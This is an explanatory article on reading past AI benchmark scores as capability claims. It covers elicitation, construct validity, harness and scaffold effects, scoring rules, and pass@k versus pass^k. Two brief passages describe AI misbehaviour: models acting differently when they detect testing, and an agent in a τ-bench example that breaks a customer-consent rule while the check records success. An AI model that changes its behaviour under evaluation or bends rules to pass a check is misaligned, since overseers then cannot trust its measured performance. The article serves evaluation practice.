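# Reporting past benchmark results as claims about what AI systems can do

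## What a benchmark score records and what a capability claim adds

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The word comes from land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, journalists and officials may cite those scores long afterwards as evidence of what AI systems can or cannot do.

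A capability claim goes beyond a benchmark score to state what an AI system can do. "The model answered 90 of 100 olympiad problems correctly" reports a score. "The model reasons like an expert mathematician" is a capability claim, and so is "AI cannot do advanced mathematics", which a reader might have concluded from an earlier model's 5 out of 100. Whether such a claim is true depends on how the evaluators ran the test, how the test relates to the claimed ability, and, if the score is old, what has changed since.

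### One run, from item to score

An imaginary benchmark contains 100 problems from past mathematics olympiads, which are competitions for school students. Each problem, called an item, has one correct final answer. The evaluator tests a model snapshot, which is one exact, unchanging version of a model. A product name is less specific, because a developer may use the same name for several snapshots over a year.

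The evaluator chooses settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's wording and how long the model may reason before answering. The evaluator then starts the harness, the software that runs the test. For each item, the harness sends the model the problem with some instructions, for example to put the final answer on the last line. The model returns its working and a final answer. The harness picks out the final answer, compares it with the correct one on file, and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

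The metric is the rule that turns answers into grades and grades into a number. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, careful evaluators give it several attempts at each item and average them. With n items and k attempts at each:

score = (1/n) × the sum, over all items, of (correct attempts at the item ÷ k)

A model that attempts each of 100 problems four times and gets 360 of the 400 attempts right scores 90%. It could be solving 90 problems every time and the other ten never, or solving every problem nine times in ten. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, reports a less extreme case from real data. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent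 on any single question in the table task than in the logic task, but their accuracy varied more across the table questions.

An evaluator can put a model inside a scaffold, which is the tools, memory and control code that let the model work through a task in steps. For example, the model might write a short program, read the output and try again. The score then measures the model and the scaffold together.

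Elicitation is the effort an evaluator spends on prompts, tools, scaffolds and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. Too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, while too much on the same items fits the prompts to those items and inflates the result. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union advise looking closely at two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the published result (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). They offer this as a rule of thumb. It leaves few items for the published result when a benchmark is small, and with the 100 olympiad problems that result would be based on only 20 to 30.

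The same guide recommends that evaluators keep the full logs of a run, along with the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the test code and all the settings. With those details attached, a score is a historical record, for example that this model version got 90% on these items on a given date under given settings. That record stays true whatever later models score.

### From the score to the claim

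Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, imagine a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, and they compare two things that someone might conclude from this. One is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The other is that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. Four of the authors use the olympiad example again in a guide for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), published by the university's institute for human-centred AI. Drawn out in full, the route from score to sweeping claim runs through five statements:

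- This snapshot scored 90% on these 100 olympiad problems.
- It would score about 90% on other problems of the same kind.
- It has expert mathematical reasoning.
- It can do an expert mathematician's work.
- AI can do an expert mathematician's work.

Even someone who reports only the score assumes that the test harness read the answers correctly, that the provider served the model without faults, and that the model did not find the solutions in the test environment.

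Anyone who expects a similar score on similar problems is assuming that the 100 items are a fair sample of some larger population. NIST calls accuracy on the items themselves benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across the larger population generalised accuracy. The assumption can easily fail because people write problems for their own purposes. For example, writers of Olympiad-style exams that forbid calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on these exams is poor evidence of how a system would do on problems with large, awkward numbers.

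"Expert mathematical reasoning" cannot be measured directly. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a thing a construct, as opposed to a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. Inferring expert reasoning from an olympiad score assumes construct validity, which means that the test measures what it is said to measure. Stanford HAI objects that expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking), which olympiad items leave largely untested. The model may well have the ability, but this score is weak evidence for it.

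The claim about linear algebra is much easier to support. An evaluator can give a range of models both the olympiad problems and the textbook questions and see whether the scores rise together. If they do, the olympiad score can be used to predict the textbook score, even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is. This use seems to me too narrow for people who want to know how capable a model is, but prediction is still useful, and it is why Salaudeen and colleagues resist discarding a benchmark just because its scores don't support the broadest interpretation.

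Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that no test can observe directly, such as personality, and they still disagree about what it requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes three influential accounts. One, the nomological account favoured in the title, holds that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, and that a test is valid if its scores follow those relations. Scores on a valid Olympiad test should therefore rise with scores on proof-writing, and much less with scores on factual recall. Another, the inferential account from the psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, bases validity on the evidence and assumptions that link a score to a particular interpretation and use.

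For AI, the web is mostly missing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, attribute part of the problem to researchers, who tend to go straight from a loose concept to a test without first writing an explicit definition to check the test against. Others look for the construct in the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, fits a statistical model to a large set of leaderboard results to extract underlying capabilities. Its estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to model size. Better prediction helps, but someone still has to decide what to call each capability.

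The claim about a mathematician's work adds the assumption that test conditions resemble working conditions, an assumption evaluators call external validity. Olympiad problems are fully stated and guaranteed to have solutions. A working mathematician has to decide which questions are worth asking, and may spend months trying to prove a conjecture that turns out to be false.

Replacing the name of the tested snapshot with "AI" makes the claim about a whole class of systems. Academic papers do the same when they test a few models and write about "language models". One success is enough to show that some AI system can do a task, but a negative claim about AI assumes that no other model would have succeeded and that better elicitation would not have helped. If the claim is in the present tense, it also assumes that no model released since can do the task.

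### What 445 benchmarks had in common

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest check on these assumptions among the works discussed here. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

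The reviewers coded every paper for the phenomenon its authors set out to measure, the task, the metric and the claims they made. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is moderate, so the percentages that depend on judgement are approximate.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. For the rest, a reader can't tell from the article whether a two-point gap between models is more than luck. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The problem of the calculator-free exam also comes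 from this review, in which 12.3% of benchmarks took their items solely from datasets that were at hand and another 27.0% did so in part.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, and they try them out on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Its creators describe both the reasoning and the arithmetic task, but do not separate reading comprehension from logic |
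| Measure only that phenomenon | Arithmetic slips can cost marks; the creators gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
| Build a representative set of items | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results; reworded questions would make it more robust |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The creators wrote the items from scratch |
| Prepare for contamination (exposure to the items in training) | It needs a set of withheld items; models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind |
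| Compare models statistically | The sample is large, and the creators report variation over several runs |
| Analyse the errors | The creators did not; later researchers did |
| Justify construct validity | The creators compare it with older problem sets, but say little about how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but find its validity unclear when people treat it as a test of "logical reasoning". The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which matters for anyone reading press coverage. It also stops at 2024.

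Low scores need the same scrutiny. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a structured format that can itself be hard for a model to produce. A model that solves an olympiad problem but writes the answer in the wrong place may get 0, which looks like a failure at mathematics.

### Who relies on old scores

Researchers use past scores to choose what to work on. If a score overstates an ability, they may assume a problem is solved, and a developer who trains towards a poor test improves only at that test. If a score understates an ability, a line of research can lose support. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed the leading AI methods doing no better than simple statistical ones. According to the article, the result helped cause a long slump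 in interest and funding for AI research, well beyond speech.

Buyers also rely on these claims. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. An inflated claim can lead a company to replace staff with a system that cannot do their jobs, and a claim that is too low or out of date can lead it to pass over a tool that would have worked. Journalists often receive a score with the claim already attached. Stanford HAI cites OpenAI's "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on graduate exams and Anthropic's "graduate-level reasoning" for Claude. A reporter who repeats such a phrase without describing the test behind it passes the error on to readers.

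Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, a category that carries extra duties. A developer could face those duties unnecessarily if a score overstates its model's abilities, and a dangerous model could escape the scrutiny it needs if a score understates them.

Forecasters read old scores as points on a trend, so an error at one date distorts the estimated rate of progress. Suppose models could really have scored 40% one year and 60% the next, a gain of 20 points. If weak elicitation cut the earlier score to 20%, the forecaster would see a gain of 40 points and expect the next milestone too soon. If leaked answers raised the earlier score to 55%, the apparent gain would be only 5 points and the forecaster would expect the milestone too late.

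## How test conditions change the score

Weak elicitation, which misled the forecaster in that example, is only one way test conditions change a score. Evaluators make choices at almost every step of a run, so two teams that give the same model the same benchmark can publish quite different results. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, goes through these choices and measures the effects of several.

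### Model, provider and prompt

The model tested in a benchmark run may differ from the product that customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's new flagship model, gives a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran that test without its production safeguards. The released model refuses to write such attacks, so the score is evidence about Astra without safeguards but only weak evidence about the product. On two other tests, the scores OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.

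The score also depends on which company serves the model, especially for open models, which anyone with the hardware can host. Epoch ran several of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. In a chart from this work, which appears in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scores around 80% with two providers and below 40% with two others. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and some rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for the scores it publishes, so the differences partly reflect unreliable service. Someone who saw only a low score would probably conclude that GLM-4.6 is bad at science.

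Epoch found that providers served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. This is a problem because people want independent results soonest for new models. Other faults are harder to spot. One provider never received the reasoning setting Epoch sent through an intermediary, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may also degrade a model, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision. It advises evaluators to check a few items against published scores before the full run.

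Even the interface between the harness and the model can change a score. MiniMax, a model developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

Epoch compared four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found that each worded the prompt differently. Some tell the model to think step by step, while others ask only for the letter of the answer in a fixed format. The libraries also use different default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1), which control how randomly the model chooses words. When Epoch varied prompt and temperature with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

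The Decoder attributes that range to configuration, but Epoch is more cautious. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single configuration varied about as much. The figures therefore give more reason to distrust small score gaps on GPQA Diamond than to conclude that prompts change the score. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation, because how a provider groups requests can change the output.

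Prompts matter more when a model has to carry out a long task. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid needless test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI took the message from Astra's instructions in Codex, its coding product, and did not optimise it for the benchmark. The message is sensible, but OpenAI mentions it only for Astra, so readers can't tell how much it would have helped the other models in the table.

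### Effort, tools and scaffold

Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they work through a problem before they answer. According to the international network, more effort generally raises the score and the cost, though how much depends on the subject. The score doesn't always rise with effort. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI publishes the highest score at any effort level, so neighbouring figures in its table may come from different settings.

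Tools change what a benchmark measures. ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to write and run code, and Astra wrote its own software for each game, including a program that found paths through a maze. The people who had played the same games for comparison had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An agent with internet access may also find the benchmark's answers online.

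Tools are one part of the scaffold. Epoch tested the effect of the whole scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Weaker models are generally more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, so a poor one can exaggerate the gap between a weak model and a strong one. Epoch calls the scaffold the biggest influence on performance, but elsewhere in the same analysis it says this of the provider. Both statements can be true if the first is about tasks that take many steps and the second is about open models available from many providers.

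### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that explores aimlessly scores lower even if it finishes the game.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) attributes much of Sol's poor performance to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

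OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with settings that kept its reasoning between turns and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output text. OpenAI put the average human tester's score at 48%. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

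When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published both results the same day. It calls the two setups harnesses, although what differs between them is the model's memory, which belongs to the scaffold. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. These are the scores on the Semi-Private games, a set separate from the public ones, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

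| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the adapter. The adapter runs cost less at every effort level. On games the model solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text developers use to measure a model's work) with the adapter. A possible reason, based on OpenAI's account of Sol, is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to spend effort reconstructing it.

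OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. In a footnote, OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models through one neutral interface, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and it expects a future general intelligence to solve them in the Standard harness. It will report both scores from now on.

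The trouble began when people compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% from the adapter next to Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated this comparison without the caveat about harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's 7.8%.

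But that headline goes too far in the other direction. With nearly the same memory settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, where it had also scored higher in the official harness. The new settings cannot account for the remaining gap to 99.9%, so the model must have improved a great deal as well.

### Limits and missing items

A limit on steps, tokens, time or money can end an attempt before the model has finished. Epoch found that gpt-oss needs a limit above 32,000 tokens per answer on GPQA Diamond, and dropped several providers with lower limits. OpenAI had a similar problem on a version of ExploitBench that uses recent software flaws, where Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's score with the 300-turn limit, but about three and a half times its score with fewer limits.

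Step limits can also change which model appears better. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. When the evaluator lowers the maximum number of steps from 500 to 150, Claude Opus 4.7 drops from 13.9% of tasks completed to 4.6%, while GPT-5.5 stays at 13.0%. These results are from Snorkel AI's page *OSWorld 2.0*; the company supported the project.

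The reason is that one step can contain a single action or several. GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once and averaged about 95 steps per task even with the longer limit. Opus 4.7 sent one action at a time and averaged 318 steps, so the shorter limit cut off much of its work. When Yuan and colleagues also let Opus 4.7 batch its actions, with a limit of 500 steps, it completed 18.2% of tasks. Opus 4.7 can therefore look well behind GPT-5.5, about level with it or clearly ahead, depending on the step limit and whether it can batch actions, which have little to do with office work.

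Some items never produce a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve. An evaluator can instead count missing items as failures. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on OSWorld 2.0, gives a zero for one task whose setup failed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise marks tasks as incorrect when a model does not produce a full set of outputs.

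Refusals also affect scores. OpenAI left Claude Fable out of its comparisons on three biology and chemistry benchmarks because Fable refused most of the questions. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would have produced a low score that mainly reflected Anthropic's safety policy. On a health benchmark, OpenAI replaced Fable 5.1's refusals with answers from another Anthropic model, Opus 5. The resulting score is for two models combined, though it may be close to what a customer would receive if the product makes the same substitution.

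### Full completion or partial credit

At the end of the run, the scoring rule can matter more than anything before it. Each task in OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the harness checks how many of them the final state satisfies. This gives a task score *s* between 0 and 1, from which evaluators calculate two results for *N* tasks:

partial score = 100 × (the sum of all the task scores *s*) ÷ *N*

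binary completion = 100 × (the number of tasks with *s* = 1) ÷ *N*

An agent that earns 90% of the points on every task gets a partial score of 90% and a binary completion score of 0%. Real agents show the same pattern with a smaller gap. The first three results below come from Yuan and colleagues, who let each model send actions in batches. The last two come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which introduces two computer-use models.

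| Model | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |

Opus 4.7 finished more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score, so the scoring rule determines which model ranks higher. Yuan and colleagues use binary completion as their main measure, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* also charts binary completion. OpenAI used the partial score for Astra's launch. The text of its announcement gives 72.6%, but only the table further down names the scoring rule.

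The scoring rule accounts for 34 points of the 52-point gap between Astra's 72.6% and Opus 4.8's 20.6%, because Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% under the partial rule used for Astra. The gap therefore does not show that Astra gets through three and a half times as much work. Even 54.8% and 72.6% are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the 82 of the 108 tasks that work without internet access. On those tasks, under the partial rule, OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra.

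Whether a claim should rest on binary completion or partial credit depends on the work. An expense report with one wrong figure may be rejected, so binary completion is the better guide to whether an agent can do that job alone. Partial credit is more useful to a researcher who wants to see progress on tasks that no agent yet finishes, or to an employer who plans to have a person check and complete the work. However, partial credit can overstate what an agent achieved, because the task may depend on the one checkpoint it missed.

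The grader can also vary. In OSWorld 2.0, about 11.5% of the total score comes from a language model's judgement, and Epoch warns that the choice of judge can change results substantially. Developers sometimes change the grading too. OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0 in its report on Fable 5.1, and that OpenAI's own figures for Claude follow the official settings.

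### The same settings or the best settings

An evaluator can give every model the same settings or give each model the settings that suit it best. Epoch recommends a shared, standardised scaffold for comparing models, and developers' own leading products, such as Claude Code, for finding out how far the most capable systems have come. ARC Prize and OpenAI agree that settings matter, but disagree about which ones make a comparison fair.

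ARC Prize wants differences in score to come from the models. If developers build their own harnesses, some of the problem-solving may be the engineers' work. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game, but the engineers' strategies did not carry over to an unfamiliar one, where it scored 0%.

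OpenAI objects that identical settings can still favour some models over others. It trains its models to keep their reasoning from turn to turn and sells them that way, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions they were not built for. OpenAI therefore recommends its production settings for comparisons as well. The Duke result doesn't rebut this objection, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no strategy for any particular game.

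Developers who choose their own test settings can keep changing them until the score goes up. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers cited by The Next Web, call this "benchmaxxing". Some developers will also put more work into choosing settings than others, so a comparison of their scores partly measures effort.

The international network addresses this problem by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders for every model. Whether models should produce their answers under the same conditions depends on the question. An evaluator testing whether a particular prompt works better with one model than another should keep the prompt and settings the same. An evaluator testing what a model can do should look for the conditions in which it performs best, because a prompt that suits the model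 badly reveals little about its abilities. The network also asks evaluators to record each change they make, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

By this reasoning, 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with other models in the Standard harness, and 99.9% shows what Astra can do with its memory features switched on. Any developer who uses OpenAI's interface can turn on those features, so the higher score describes a system they can build. A low score under standard settings is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Two general-purpose settings were enough to triple Sol's score on the public set, but in July a reader of the official results could have concluded from its 7.8% that it was almost unable to learn new games.

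Both figures may be unsuitable for a company that plans to use the model in its own scaffold. In that case, the network advises testing under conditions as close as practical to the intended use. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### The conditions that must travel with a score

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes that people compare a new score with the last one without reading how either was produced. Even a fairly detailed leaderboard may not explain why two scores differ. Snorkel AI's page lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same effort level and the same batching of actions, once with 44.3% of tasks completed and once with 31.4%.

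A full log belongs in an appendix or a public file. For a simple question-and-answer test, the exact prompt and temperature can usually stay there too. The following details need to stay with the score wherever someone repeats it:

- the model version and provider, and whether safeguards were on
- the reasoning effort
- the scaffold, including tools, internet access and what the model could remember between steps
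- any limit on steps, tokens, time or cost that could have cut attempts short
- the benchmark version, the items used, and the treatment of missing items and refusals
- the scoring rule
- who ran the test, and when

Most test conditions can be described in a sentence or two. For example, in September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3, in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. Astra scored 62.7% on a scale that compares its number of actions with a human baseline.

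## Best, typical and worst case results

A model's answers vary between attempts even under fixed conditions, so an evaluator who runs each item several times must choose how to combine the results into one score. The score can be the average success rate, the share of items the model solves at least once, or the share it solves every time. These scores can differ by tens of percentage points, and they support different claims about what the model can do.

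### Scoring repeated attempts

Mean success, the ordinary benchmark score, is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both equal mean success when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

An evaluator can also take a majority vote by collecting k answers to an item and grading only the most common one. This works for answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers or letters, but two programs or essays will rarely match. The most common answer can be correct even on an item the model usually gets wrong, as long as its wrong answers differ from one another.

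To estimate pass@k and pass^k for an item, the evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The evaluator then averages the results over all the items. Suppose a model succeeds on 7 of 10 attempts at one item, and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 3 contain two failures and 21 contain two successes. Pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or 93%, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%, although mean success is 70%.

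Calculating pass@k and pass^k directly from the observed 70%, as 1 − 0.3² = 91% and 0.7² = 49% for k = 2, makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average. The error is largest when there are few attempts.

The measures can differ widely. Suppose Model A always solves the first of two items and solves the second 20% of the time, while Model B solves each item 60% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
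|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving item 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of solving item 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Mean success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 84% | 99% |
| Majority vote over 5 answers | 53% | 68% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 8% |

Model A has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing the second item five times in a row, so it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once. Averaging that with 100% for the first item gives a pass@5 of 84%. Model A almost never solves the second item five times in a row, so its pass^5 is 50%. Model B has only a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of failing an item five times in a row, but also only an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of solving it five times in a row. The majority-vote row assumes that the right answer needs at least three of the five votes. The two models have the same average score, which hides these differences.

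### Which figure suits which claim

A claim that a model can or cannot ever do something describes its best-case result. If a model writes a working attack on a software flaw once in 100 attempts, the claim that it cannot write this attack is false. Pass@k also suits hazards where one success is enough to cause harm, because an attacker may be able to try many times and see at once whether the attack worked. For these hazards, k should be close to the number of attempts a real attacker could make. If a failed attempt would alert the target, a small k is more realistic.

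Mean success rate suits ordinary use, where someone asks once, reads the answer and can reject it. For unsupervised work in which a single failure is serious, a buyer needs to know how often the agent completes a whole series of jobs without failing. If outcomes are independent, an agent that succeeds on 99% of jobs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 jobs without a failure.

By these standards, Model B is better for someone who can check five answers and keep the right one, while Model A is better for someone who needs a correct answer every time, provided they give it only the first item.

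### Finding the right answer among many

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much results depend on this assumption. Their paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. Pass@k came from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. Because the number of problems solved this way varies a lot from run to run, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and used the estimator above.

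A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. When it made 100 attempts and the tests were used to select a correct program, it solved 77.5%. Chen and colleagues compare this selection to an oracle that already knows the tests. They point out that someone using the model to complete code as they type has no such oracle and wants to see a single suggestion. So they also selected one of the 100 programs without the tests, by taking the one the model gave the highest average probability per token. This solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points over a single attempt, compared with about 40 points when the tests were used.

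The 77.5% therefore describes what a programmer with a good set of tests could get from the model. A mathematician with proof-checking software is in a similar position. Someone asking for legal advice usually has no comparable way to check answers, so for them a high pass@k may only mean that the right answer is somewhere among many wrong ones.

Another flaw in pass@k is that it rises with k even though the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues show one problem that Codex had a 0.5% chance of solving on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success would be 39% in 100 attempts and more than 99% in 1,000. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 94% chance of finding the right answer within ten attempts. A best-case score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing k, and on multiple-choice tests it is of little use even when k is known.

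The best sampling temperature also depends on k. One of the smaller Codex models scored highest on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts. If a developer publishes both scores at their best temperatures, the scores describe the same model under two different settings.

Researchers still use the estimator. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), on training models to write code in several programming languages, gives the same formula and notes that it reduces to average correctness at k = 1. Pass@1 is therefore mean success, although it can look like a best-case score to a reader who has just learned what pass@100 means.

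### Success on every attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in their paper on *τ-bench* (also written tau-bench), a customer-service benchmark. They contrast coding, where extra attempts can help someone find a solution, with customer service, where the agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the order and changes the shop's database. At the end, the harness checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer any information they needed. The conversation can differ each time because both the agent and the simulated customer vary their wording.

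GPT-4o, one of the best models available at the time, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the 115 retail tasks and about 35% at the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was only about 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the others. The actual result lies between the two, so GPT-4o solved some tasks reliably and many others only some of the time. These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about current agents, but the measure is still in use. *CAST* (August 2026), a paper on training agents to use tools over long tasks, scores them by pass^k.

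A high pass^k still doesn't establish the true worst case, because it covers only the inputs the evaluator tried. Eight attempts at a τ-bench task all involve the same customer with the same request, and an agent that passes all eight might fail with a customer who is confused or impatient. *CAST* also uses τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench with 218 tasks in four industries, in which the simulated customers have different personas. This tests more of the ways an agent can fail, but any finite set of customers will leave some out, so the real worst case may be lower than the worst result the evaluator found.

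Scores can also be too high. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may reach the correct final database while breaking a rule, for example by processing a return before the customer has explicitly agreed to it. The harness would record a success, and eight such successes would count towards pass^8.

### Best and worst wording

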